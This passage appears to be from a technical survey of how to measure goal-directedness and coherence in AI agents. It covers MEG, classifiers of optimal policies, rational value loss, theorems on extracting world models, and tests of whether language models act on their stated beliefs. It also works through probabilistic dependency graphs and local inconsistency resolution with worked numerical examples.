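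Fitting β also makes the measure independent of the scale of the utilities. If β stayed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log-probability of the perfect mouse's moves from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed. When β is fitted, its best value halves and the score stays the same.

For a single decision, the formula equals log N minus the entropy of the observed policy, minus the smallest divergence from any softmax policy. MEG is therefore higher for predictable behaviour as well as for a good fit. In the safe-or-risky choice, always taking the safe act has a MEG of 0.693 and taking it 60% of the time has a MEG of 0.020, the reverse of their order at λ = 0.1. But always taking the risky act also scores 0.693, because β can be negative and the best fit is then a policy that favours the act with the lowest utility. MacDermott and colleagues note this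 and suggest an optional correction that makes the score negative for any agent that does worse than random.

A single choice between two acts is also too easy to fit. Whatever the agent's probability of taking the safe act, some value of β matches it, so the smallest divergence is always zero and MEG depends only on how predictable the agent is. Suppose instead that the risky act's chance of success is 0.4 in half the cases and 0.6 in the other half, and the agent knows which case it faces. An agent that always takes the better act still scores 0.693 per decision. An agent that always takes the safe act is just as predictable but scores 0, because no single β predicts its choices across the two cases better than a uniform guess.

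MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points on a goal square in the top right, but loses 10 on the cliff squares between the two corners and 1 on every other square. Wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff with probability 0.3. In the first experiment, the agent replaced its best move with a random one at rates between 0.1 and 0.9, and its MEG fell towards zero as the rate rose. In the second, the researchers extended the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge and measured the MEG of the best policy for each size. MEG fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success is weaker evidence that an agent is deliberately pursuing a goal when many policies could achieve it.

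They also measured MEG without assuming a particular goal, by searching a large class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MEG measured this way stayed high in the second experiment because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares explained its behaviour well. This is sensible for a measure of goal-directedness, but it shows that the search can attribute to an agent a goal that nobody gave it.

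The set of possible goals must be restricted, because every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. The score also depends on which situations the agent encounters, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if one different action at the start leads them to different parts of the environment. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the definition has conceptual and technical problems, and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The dependence on chosen variables supports at least the weaker claim that a MEG score is relative to a description of the agent's choices and possible goals.

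A further difficulty with using MEG to measure coherence is that it calculates expected utility from the real environment. If the risky act succeeds with probability 0.7 but the agent believes the probability is 0.4, always taking the safe act fits the agent's beliefs perfectly. Yet with the correction for worse-than-random behaviour, the agent's MEG is −0.693. Using the agent's own world model instead of the environment would change the score to +0.693 and make MEG a measure of coherence, but this requires first finding out what that model is.

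### Scoring a policy without knowing its goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, dispense with both the agent's beliefs and its actual goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One draws a policy at random, and the other draws a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score is the ratio of the probabilities that each method would produce the observed policy π₀:

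G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward) / P(π₀ | random policy)

If both methods are equally likely beforehand, this ratio equals c/(1 − c) by Bayes' theorem, where c is the probability that π₀ came from a random reward. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate c from examples. They also use sparse rewards, which give value to only some states or moves, because an agent may have to plan many steps ahead to reach the rewarded ones.

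The ratio is uninformative in the safe-or-risky choice. If the utilities of the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the safe act is better exactly half the time. A policy chosen at random also has an even chance of always taking the safe act, so G is 1 for both deterministic policies. The measure is informative only in environments where some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others.

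Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 such environments, each with ten states and four acts, in which the agent could always choose to stay where it was. They computed optimal policies for half of them and random policies for the other half. The best single predictor of whether a policy was optimal or random was how often it stayed in place, followed by how many other states it could reach from the states it visited. Policies with high scores stayed in place less and could reach more states. A small neural network classified the policies no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

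These results show that optimal policies for typical goals share visible features, but not that those features are a test of coherence. An agent that wants only to remain where it is will stay in place at every opportunity, as its beliefs and goals require, but this classifier will label it aimless.

The pair also tried the approach on LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's openly available language model. They fine-tuned versions of it on mathematics problems, giving feedback on one random token (a word or part of a word) of each answer, on ten tokens or on all of them, to mimic sparse and dense rewards. A classifier that read the models' internal activations ranked the one-token versions as the most sparsely trained, then the ten-token versions, then the rest, even for a second set of problems. The classifier can therefore detect a trace of how a model was trained, but it is still an assumption that this trace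 has anything to do with pursuing goals.

### Measuring the loss in value

A different response to the faults of KL divergence is to measure what the agent loses by its choices. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this for agents that learn from numerical rewards. Let Q\*(s, a) be the true expected total reward from taking act a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The rational value loss of an act is then

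loss(s, a) = maximum of Q\*(s, ·) − Q\*(s, a)

and the expected rational value risk of a policy is its average loss at each step in deployment, added over all steps. In the safe-or-risky choice this equals regret, so always taking the safe act scores 0 and taking it 60% of the time scores 0.04. No single slip can make the score infinite when rewards have limits, and an agent gets no credit for randomness. The score does depend on the units of reward, so doubling every reward doubles it.

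Qian and colleagues deliberately use true values. They acknowledge that an agent can be rational relative to its beliefs and still act badly. But they argue that large training sets and opaque training make an agent's capabilities hard to examine, and that its behaviour matters more directly to the people it affects. Under their definition, an agent that wrongly believes the risky act is worse would do better to act against that belief. Their score therefore measures success, and an incoherent agent can outscore a coherent one if its errors happen to be lucky.

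One of their formulas is closer to coherence, although they introduce it because the true values, Q\*, are often unavailable. It replaces Q\* with the learning algorithm's estimates, Q̂. The loss is then zero whenever the agent takes the act that is best by its own estimates, even if those estimates are false. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, this substitution adds at most 2Hε to their bound on the error over H steps.

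Their main theorem limits the rational risk gap, which is the difference between a policy's value risk in deployment and its average value loss in training. The limit grows with:

- the distance between the training and deployment environments, in both their starting states and their dynamics
- the complexity of the class of value functions, meaning how easily it can fit random noise
- the number of available acts and the length of an episode.

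A further term shrinks as the number of training episodes grows, but the others may not, so even unlimited training in an unchanged environment does not guarantee a gap of zero. The proof also assumes that states from different training episodes are independent, although a learning agent's later policies depend on its earlier experience.

For the experiments, Qian and colleagues trained a Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates Q, on two small grid tasks called Taxi and Cliff Walking. During training, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's act with a random one, and the researchers then measured the agent without this interference. The gap grew as the rate of replacement rose from 0 to 70%. They also tested regularisation, which here penalises large network weights, at a replacement rate of 10%:

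| Penalty strength | Gap in Taxi | Gap in Cliff Walking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | 206.67 ± 26.50 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.07 ± 5.71 | 150.13 ± 18.08 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26.95 ± 25.04 | 167.81 ± 12.83 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.31 ± 6.79 | 206.66 ± 46.32 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.16 ± 5.55 | 162.72 ± 16.84 |

The strongest penalty gives the smallest gap in both tasks, but the relationship is uneven. In Taxi, the weakest penalty works almost as well as the strongest, and in Cliff Walking a penalty of 10⁻⁶ makes no difference. Qian and colleagues report full agreement with their theory, but with five runs per setting and wide variation, the table is stronger evidence that regularisation helps than for any particular explanation of why.

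### Where the world model comes from

A designer can sometimes state what the agent's world model is, because some systems have a separate component that predicts the next state. An observer can give this component and the goal to a planning algorithm to derive the policy they imply. Many agents, including most language models, have no such component, so the observer has to ask the agent for its beliefs or infer them from its behaviour.

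Richens and Everitt's theorem shows how inference from behaviour can work when the observer knows the agent's utility function. In the safe-or-risky choice, suppose the observer intervenes so that, with probability α, the risky act is certain to succeed, and otherwise it works as usual. If the act usually succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is now α + (1 − α)p. The observer tells the agent about the intervention and raises α from zero until the agent switches to the risky act. A switch at α = 1/6 means 1/6 + (5/6)p = 0.5, so p = 0.4.

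The proof repeats this procedure for every relevant part of the environment. As Levine sets out the theorem, the agent's regret must be at most δ under every intervention in a family, where each intervention changes the value of some variable or hides some of the agent's observations. The agent must know which intervention is in force. Its decision must affect its utility directly, without changing the environment variables that also affect that utility. Under these conditions and some technical ones, the extracted causal model is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ its possible error grows in proportion to δ.

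The error arises because an agent that is permitted some regret need not switch exactly at the point of indifference. In the example, an agent with a permitted regret of 0.05 could switch at any α between about 0.08 and 0.25. An observer who assumed that it switched exactly at indifference would then infer a chance of success anywhere between 0.33 and 0.45.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the state fully, acts deterministically and accepts goals such as "reach this state, then that one". For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The proof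 does not assume that the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms or learned in any particular way.

To extract the model, an algorithm repeatedly offers the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways, and records which way its first act commits it to. One such goal might be to try an act many times and have it succeed either at most r times or more than r times. A competent agent commits to the more likely option, so the value of r at which its choice changes indicates the act's chance of success. For a transition with true probability P, the error of the extracted probability is at most

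√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.4 and the agent is optimal for goals of up to 101 stages, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.22, but it falls to 0.02 if the agent maintains that tenth for goals of up to 10,001 stages. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have accurate information about its environment if it maintains its relative success rate over very long tasks. In experiments, Richens and colleagues' algorithms could also recover accurate models from agents that strongly violated the theorem's competence assumption.

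The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about the size of the transition probabilities. Its choices show which act is more likely to reach the goal at the next step, but not how likely. The earlier theorem can handle single decisions because the observer can mix interventions in known proportions to find the exact point at which the agent is indifferent.

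Neither theorem provides an independent world model for scoring coherence. Both assume that the agent is competent in the real environment, so the model extracted from the agent approximates that environment. Comparing this model with the agent's behaviour therefore largely measures competence again. Levine adds that the first theorem does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents such a model internally.

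Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour becomes circular when the agent may be incompetent. An observer who assumes that the agent acts well will infer a belief that justifies its choices, even if the agent believes something else. Richens and colleagues present planning, goal inference and model extraction as three versions of one problem. Planning derives the policy from the goal and the world model, goal inference derives the goal from the other two, and model extraction derives the world model. A coherence score needs separate evidence for each of the three, because deriving one from the others assumes the fit that the score is meant to test.

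An observer can avoid this circularity by inferring the belief from some choices and testing it on others. In the safe-or-risky choice, a switch at α = 1/6 indicates a belief of 0.4. If the observer then removes the intervention and lowers the utility of the safe outcome, the agent should switch to the risky act when that utility falls below 0.4. If it switches only at 0.3, no single belief about the risky act fits both sets of choices. This is evidence of incoherence if the observer has the utilities right.

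### Language models' stated beliefs and their actions

Before comparing a language model's statements with its actions, a researcher can check whether the statements agree with one another. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tests models by asking the same question several times and counting contradictory answers, using questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The leading models in the study rarely contradicted themselves. Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow tasks to create examples of particular faults often did, including on questions about their own minds and about AI safety. When a model contradicts itself on a question, it has no single stated position to compare with its behaviour.

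*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) cites the study as evidence that beliefs and actions can be inconsistent. Checking the direction of a bet is a useful first test because it needs few assumptions, but measuring the size of an inconsistency is harder. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 but refuses a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point otherwise. The bet's expected value is 0.8 points. If the implied policy is a softmax, the surprise of the refusal is 1.17 nats with λ = 1 and 8 nats with λ = 0.1, and the model's answers don't determine which λ is right.

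Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid the problem with tests that assume neither a value of λ nor a utility function. They described patients in four medical settings to language models from several families. In one conversation they asked for the probability that the patient had a condition, and in another they asked for a decision, so that the first answer could not influence the second. They then checked two properties that the stated probability should have if the model acts on it.

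First, the stated probability should reflect all the information about the patient's condition that the model uses to make its decision. Suppose a model gives a hundred patients the same 30% probability of being ill but orders a test for only half of them. If the tested patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues measured this by predicting patients' true conditions, first from the stated probabilities alone and then from the probabilities and decisions together.

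As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should also move towards acts that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill. This second test is necessary because a model that reports random probabilities and acts at random would pass the first.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the data fit some agent that holds the stated beliefs and approximately maximises expected utility if and only if both properties hold. The class of such agents is wide and includes all softmax policies. They require that the agent's utility depend only on its act and on whether the patient is ill, not on other details of the description. Without this restriction, any pattern of decisions would count as rational, since one could always suppose that the agent likes to order tests for patients whose descriptions include certain details.

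The models' stated probabilities left out some information, though little for the strongest models. Passing both tests would show only that some utility function reconciles a model's statements with its decisions, and that function might not be the one its users intended.

Smolin and Wilder predict some answers from others, and they also test whether models follow stated goals. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, which player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Every model answered 16 separate prompts per case. Three asked for a probability assessment in different forms, and thirteen asked for a decision.

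Their statistical model assumes that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, it has the form

log-odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z, with βⱼ > 0

so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. If the answers had no common basis, the predictions would fail.

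For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. The researchers' statistical model remained accurate on a new area or type of question for the strongest models, but not for the weaker ones. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full estimate, so their statements are good evidence of whatever guides their decisions.

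Predictability is a weaker property than coherence, because each decision has its own αⱼ and βⱼ. A model could accept one bet whenever z exceeds 0.2 and an equivalent bet only when z exceeds 0.7, and still be perfectly predictable. Smolin and Wilder therefore also compared each model's effective threshold with the one its instructions implied. They presented the same decision as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. For example, a threshold of one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1.

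GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models, came closest to the instructed thresholds and treated the three versions nearly alike. Weaker models often required more confidence when the decision was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, since risk aversion could explain it. A score based on divergence from the instructed goal would still count it as incoherence, because the score cannot distinguish an agent that fails to pursue its goal from one whose goal the observer has misdescribed.

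A model's stated beliefs also depend on the reasoning it produces before answering. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. The answers usually predicted the models' decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A researcher who elicits a belief in one conversation and observes an action in another may therefore find a gap even when belief and action are consistent within each conversation.

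## Inconsistency in probabilistic models and when reducing it yields correct inference

Checking a stated probability against a decision compares only two things. Most agents hold many beliefs, which come from different sources and cover overlapping subjects, and these beliefs can conflict when taken together.

### Graphs of conflicting statements

An observer can represent such conflicts with the model that Oliver Richardson and Joseph Halpern, computer scientists at Cornell University, proposed in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*. A probabilistic dependency graph is a collection of possibly conflicting probability statements, each with a confidence weight β that measures how hard the statement is to override. The nodes of the graph are variables, such as tomorrow's weather. Each arrow carries a statement about how likely the values of one variable are, either given the value of another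 variable or unconditionally.

In one of their examples, a visitor to a foreign district thinks that the law there bans guns with probability 0.95 and bans "floomps" with probability 0.1. She then comes to suspect that "floomp" is another word for gun. She now believes with probability 0.92 that guns are banned if floomps are banned, and with the same probability that guns are legal if floomps are legal. Combined with her earlier belief about floomps, this gives a gun ban a probability of only 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164, far below 0.95. A Bayesian network would force her to give up some belief at once, but in a dependency graph she can just add an arrow for the new beliefs and delete it if she finds that she misunderstood the word.

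To measure the conflict, take any joint distribution μ, which assigns a probability to every combination of values. Its incompatibility with the graph is a weighted sum with one term for each statement a, where a concerns a target T given a source S:

incompatibility(μ) = Σₐ βₐ × average over s of KL(μ(T | s) ‖ pₐ(T | s))

The average uses μ's own probabilities for the values of the source. The inconsistency of the graph is the lowest incompatibility that any μ can have. If all the weights are positive, the inconsistency is zero only when some distribution satisfies every statement. This is similar to measuring the distance from an agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, but with KL divergence instead of squared distance.

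### Two forecasts of rain

Suppose an agent has two forecasts of rain, 0.5 and 0.9, and gives each a weight of 1. A compromise of 0.75 has a divergence of 0.131 nats from the first forecast and 0.092 nats from the second, which gives the lowest possible total, 0.223 nats. The ordinary average, 0.7, has a total of 0.236 nats. The best compromise averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so it is easiest to find from the odds. The forecasts have odds of 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

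Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, gives a formula for any two distributions p and q with weights r and s:

inconsistency = −(r + s) × log Σₓ [p(x)^r × q(x)^s]^(1/(r + s))

| Weight of the 0.5 forecast | Weight of the 0.9 forecast | Best compromise | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.839 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.634 | 0.362 |
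| 3 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.669 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.900 | 0.368 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0.500 | 0.511 |

The compromise depends only on the ratio of the weights, so tripling both leaves it at 0.75 but triples the inconsistency. If one weight is unlimited, the agent will not revise that forecast at all, and the inconsistency is an ordinary KL divergence with the fixed forecast first. One way to choose the order of the distributions in a KL score is therefore to put first the one that the agent will not revise.

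Richardson also proves that adding a statement or raising a weight never lowers the inconsistency, so an agent can be perfectly consistent by believing very little.

### The structural term

The arrows can also express a claim about causes, namely that a separate mechanism produces each target from its source. A second set of weights, α, records the agent's confidence in these claims. The structural term measures how badly a distribution fits them:

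structural term(μ) = Σₐ αₐ × H(T | S) − H(μ)

H(μ) is the entropy of the whole distribution, and H(T | S) is the average entropy that remains in the target once the source is known. The structural term compares the information needed to describe every target separately with the information needed to describe everything together. In the full definition, inconsistency is the minimum, over all μ, of the incompatibility plus γ times the structural term, where γ ≥ 0 is the weight given to structure.

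Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.5 and a rail strike a probability of 0.5, and believes nothing else. Many joint distributions fit these beliefs, including one in which the strike happens exactly when it rains. With α = 1, the structural term is 0.693 for that distribution and 0 for the one in which rain and strikes are independent. A tiny γ is enough to select the independent distribution without changing either forecast.

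Increasing γ changes the combined forecast itself. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* considers two sources that each give a probability of 0.7. As γ approaches zero, the best distribution also gives 0.7, but at γ = 1 it gives about 0.85. The paper treats this as a fault of factor graphs, an older type of model that corresponds to γ = 1. But 0.85 is correct if the agent started from even odds and the sources have independent evidence, because each source then multiplies the odds by 7/3. If both sources are repeating the same information, the correct answer is 0.7. For the forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9, raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the compromise from 0.75 to 0.9.

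The structural term can also be negative. For example, a graph with one yes-or-no variable and no arrows contains no conflict, but its total is −0.693γ. Most measurements of conflict therefore use γ = 0.

### Recovering Bayes's rule

Suppose the agent in the safe-or-risky choice can test the risky act before choosing. In the agent's model, the act has a 0.4 chance of success, and the test is positive with probability 0.8 if the act would succeed and 0.2 if it would fail. The test comes out positive.

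Let z stand for whether the act would succeed, x for the positive result and p(z, x) for the agent's joint model. The graph contains the model, with a weight of 1, and the statement that x is certain. Any distribution that leaves room for a negative result has an infinite divergence from that statement, so only the probabilities of z are still open. Since p(z, x) = p(z | x) × p(x), the incompatibility is

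Σ_z μ(z) × log [μ(z) / p(z, x)] = KL(μ(Z) ‖ p(Z | x)) − log p(x)

The last term does not depend on μ. The divergence is zero only if μ(Z) equals the posterior p(Z | x), the belief that Bayes's rule prescribes. In the example p(x) is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the posterior probability of success is 0.32/0.44, or 0.727.

The inconsistency that remains is −log 0.44, or 0.821 nats. This is the surprise of the positive result under the model, and no belief about z can remove it. Even a perfect Bayesian agent therefore has positive inconsistency whenever it observes something its model did not predict with certainty. A low score may mean only that the agent's model assigned high probability to what it observed.

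### Adjustable beliefs and variational free energy

In the calculation above, the minimisation itself finds the posterior. A real agent has to store a belief somewhere and revise it. We can represent the stored belief as another statement in the graph, q(Z), with unlimited weight. The best compromise must then agree with q, and the inconsistency becomes

F(q) = KL(q(Z) ‖ p(Z | x)) − log p(x)

This is the variational free energy, and its negative is the evidence lower bound that machine-learning researchers maximise to train many models with hidden variables. If the agent keeps its old belief of 0.4 after the positive test, F is 1.055. Raising q to 0.727 lowers F to its minimum, 0.821. Researchers use F because they can estimate it from samples of q, whereas computing −log p(x) requires a sum over every possible z, and there may be far too many to sum.

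Variational free energy concerns an observation the agent has already made. Expected free energy, which some theories use to choose acts, averages over future observations and has different properties.

Minimising F yields correct inference only if the agent can change nothing except q. If it could also change its model, it could decide that the test is always positive, which would make the observation unsurprising and reduce the inconsistency to zero. The best belief would go back to 0.4, and the agent would have learned nothing from the test.

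The observation must stay fixed as well. Suppose the agent saw the result from a distance and is only 90% sure that it was positive. If it holds that 90% fixed, minimising inconsistency gives success a probability of 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.143 = 0.669. This is Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. If the agent instead gives the observation the same finite weight as the model, the low probability that the model assigns to a positive result reduces the agent's confidence that the test was positive to 0.73, and the probability of success falls to 0.57.

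The last condition is that the posterior must be among the beliefs that q can express. If an agent could only be certain of success or certain of failure, its F would be 1.139 if certain of success and 2.120 if certain of failure. Minimising F would make it certain of success, although the evidence supports a probability of only 0.727. Practical methods that treat hidden variables as independent to save computation have a similar limitation, because those variables may be dependent in the posterior.

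### Local Inconsistency Resolution

An agent with thousands of beliefs cannot repair them all at once. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* describes an algorithm that repairs a graph piece by piece. Each statement in the graph has adjustable parameters, such as the 0.5 in a forecast of rain. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose an attention mask, which gives each statement a weight for this round. A statement with a weight of zero is out of mind.
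2. Choose a control mask, which says how freely each statement's parameters may move. Zero keeps them fixed, and infinity lets them move until they come to rest.
3. Find the joint distribution that fits the attended statements best, and calculate their inconsistency.
4. Move the parameters in the direction that reduces this inconsistency fastest, each in proportion to its control.

When the weights are non-negative and γ = 0, ignoring part of the graph underestimates the total inconsistency. Adding a belief q, as in variational inference, overestimates it.

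The control mask can determine the result completely. Suppose the agent attends to both forecasts of rain and has full control over only the 0.5 forecast. The best compromise is 0.75, so the forecast moves towards it. This raises the compromise, so the forecast keeps rising, and both end at 0.9. If the agent instead has full control over only the 0.9 forecast, both end at 0.5. The inconsistency is zero in either case, so the measure gives no reason to prefer either result.

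The paper gives a similar example with a classifier, a model that assigns a label y to an input x. The inconsistency of the classifier, the input and the label is −log p(y | x). Adjusting any of the three can reduce this inconsistency, but only adjusting the label is inference. Adjusting the classifier's parameters is training, and adjusting the input produces an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the classifier gives it the desired label.

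### Two known algorithms as special cases

Expectation–maximisation is a standard method for fitting a model when some data are missing. It alternates between estimating the missing values with the current model and refitting the model to those estimates. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* shows that the same steps arise from the graph with a model, an observation and a belief q. Full control over q sets q to the posterior, which is the estimation step. Full control over the model then maximises the average log-probability of the observed and missing values together, which is the refitting step. Both steps lower the free energy or leave it unchanged, so even an incomplete refitting step is useful.

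Lowering inconsistency in this way is a method of learning, and it needs enough data. Suppose the agent has one positive test and may adjust only its prior chance of success. The posterior is 0.727, which becomes the new prior in the refitting step. The next rounds give 0.914 and 0.977, and the sequence approaches 1. A Bayesian agent would hold the same beliefs if it received a new, independent positive result each time, but this agent reuses a single result, and its inconsistency still falls in every round. With results from many similar acts, the same procedure would estimate how often such acts succeed.

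The second algorithm, belief propagation, calculates the probability of each variable in a factor graph, which represents a distribution as a product of factors that each involve only a few variables. Neighbouring variables and factors exchange messages, and each message is a distribution that summarises what one part of the graph implies about one variable. The resolution algorithm reproduces this by attending to the incoming messages and the relevant factor, with γ at 1, and controlling only the outgoing message. The researchers prove that the algorithm's possible runs under these masks are exactly the runs of belief propagation, with its messages in various orders.

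Belief propagation gives correct answers when the graph is a tree. On graphs with loops, it may never converge. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson, Halpern and De Sa, 2023) notes that even when it converges, it can give wrong or even inconsistent answers. Each update removes local conflict, but a message can travel round a loop and be counted again as new evidence.

### Experiments

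*Local Inconsistency Resolution* tests its method on four small graphs with four to seven variables and random, conflicting statements. The initial inconsistencies ranged from 0.145 to 0.210. All the statements could be revised, and the experiment compared three ways of directing attention over 20 rounds. It also measured how far the best-fitting joint distribution moved, using total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event.

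| Attention in each round | Inconsistency removed | Change in the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All arrows | 99.2% | 0.391 |
| A random half of the arrows | 72.2% | 0.263 |
| All arrows touching one random variable | 99.4% | 0.319 |

Attention to one variable at a time worked as well as attention to the whole graph and changed the joint distribution less on average. These averages contradict the paper's text, which describes the one-variable method as the most distorting. The changes were large. With attention to all arrows, the probability of some event moved by 39 percentage points on average. The researchers measured the change because making every belief uniform would trivially remove all conflict. The statements were random, so there were no true probabilities to compare the results with. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm makes beliefs agree, but it cannot show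 that the revised beliefs are better.

A second experiment tested generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. The researchers derived the usual training loss for these networks from a dependency graph, which led them to a modified version that divides each squared error by the number of steps taken to build the object. They compared two standard losses with their modified versions on four grid tasks, each with 331,776 possible end states. In the task with the largest difference, the median distance between the learned and correct distributions fell from 1.74 to 1.23 for one loss and from 1.49 to 1.24 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 2. The modified versions found just over 99% of the high-reward states in this task, while the standard losses found all of them. In the other three tasks, the median distances were almost the same. Deriving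 the loss from the graph led to a useful change, but five runs per setting are modest evidence of how widely it helps.

### Limits on computing and repairing inconsistency

Calculating inconsistency is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every graph, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. One can even build a graph whose inconsistency gives the number of solutions to a logical puzzle. Richardson and colleagues prove that calculating inconsistency is equivalent to inference, which is calculating one variable's probability given another. For example, one can find a probability by adding a candidate answer to the graph and adjusting it until the inconsistency is lowest. An agent therefore cannot use inconsistency as a quick check on reasoning that takes too much computation to do.

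The problem is easier for graphs that are close to trees. For these, Richardson and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of variables. In their tests, it was faster and more reliable than simple optimisation methods.

Local repairs avoid some of the work, but they can make the graph as a whole more inconsistent. Suppose the agent attends to two forecasts for rain, 0.5 and 0.9, but not to a third from a trusted weather station, which is also 0.5 and has a weight of 3. The agent resolves the conflict it can see by changing its own 0.5 forecast to 0.9. The inconsistency between the two forecasts falls from 0.223 to 0, but the inconsistency among all three rises from 0.391 to 0.554.

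Even with attention to the whole graph, reducing inconsistency in small steps may not reach the minimum. If inconsistency were a convex function of the parameters, every local minimum would be a global minimum. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* proves convexity for unconditional statements under certain assumptions, but reports that it can fail for conditional ones. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* had claimed strong convexity in a case that includes conditional statements.

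A small example shows that inconsistency need not be convex in a rule's probabilities. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.5, with a weight of 1. A fixed rule, with a weight of 20, gives the train a 0.5 chance of being late whether it rains or not. An adjustable rule, also with a weight of 20, gives a 0.5 chance of lateness on wet days but makes lateness certain on dry days. The inconsistency is 0.693, and the best compromise makes rain almost certain because the two rules conflict only on dry days. If the adjustable rule instead makes lateness certain on wet days and gives it a 0.5 chance on dry days, the inconsistency is again 0.693. Halfway between these versions, where the adjustable rule gives 0.75 in both kinds of weather, the inconsistency is 1.387. A convex function could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

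The example also shows how a conflict can go undetected. When the compromise treats dry days as almost impossible, there is almost no pressure to correct the rule about them. The researchers conjecture that full control still leads to the lowest inconsistency, but they have not proved this or established when their algorithm converges.

### Is inconsistency a universal loss function?

A loss function gives the number that a machine-learning system minimises in training. Richardson argues that inconsistency can serve as a universal loss function. A designer would describe the situation as a graph, which would determine the loss, instead of choosing one by habit or trial and error. He derives many standard losses in this way. Cross-entropy, apart from a constant, is the inconsistency between a predictor and data of unlimited weight. Squared error, up to a constant factor, is the inconsistency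 between two predictions with the same normally distributed noise. Penalties on large parameters come from a prior belief that the parameters are small, and the strength of the penalty is the weight of that belief.

This approach can reveal a bad loss function. Richardson considers a designer who trains a predictor on real data, weighting each case by its probability in a simulation. When the data and the simulation agree, the predictor is more confident than either. If both give a label a probability of 0.7, for example, the predictor gives it 0.845. The corresponding graph treats the two sources as separate causes of the same outcome, which explains the added confidence. If the designer instead gives the sources ordinary confidence weights, the predictor stays at 0.7 when both sources give 0.7.

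But the claim of universality is weak evidence that inconsistency is the right thing to minimise, because almost any objective can be put in this form. Richardson takes any non-negative loss function c(x), adds a statement that some event T has probability exp(−c(x)) given x, and then asserts that T is true. If the distribution of x has unlimited weight, the inconsistency equals the average loss. The construction works equally well for sensible and absurd loss functions.

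The match between inconsistency and expected cost also depends heavily on giving the forecast unlimited weight. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.6 and costs 1, while dry weather costs nothing. With unlimited weight on the forecast, the inconsistency is the expected cost, 0.6. With a weight of 1, it is 0.477, and the best compromise lowers the probability of rain to 0.36 only because rain is costly. This shift matters even more once the graph contains an agent's utilities and acts. Richardson acknowledges that recovering a given loss may require "questionable modeling choices with absolute certainty".

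*Local Inconsistency Resolution* obtains some of its special cases with weights that seem hard to justify in advance. Reproducing generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another classifies images as real or generated, requires each network to give a weight of −1 to one of the statements. A negative weight rewards disagreement, so the total no longer measures conflict. For generative flow networks, the weights depend on how much less likely a sequence of steps is under one part of the model than under another, and one weight is negative whenever the two likelihoods differ. The paper also reproduces the attention layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, but only by setting the weights from the transformer's attention formula.

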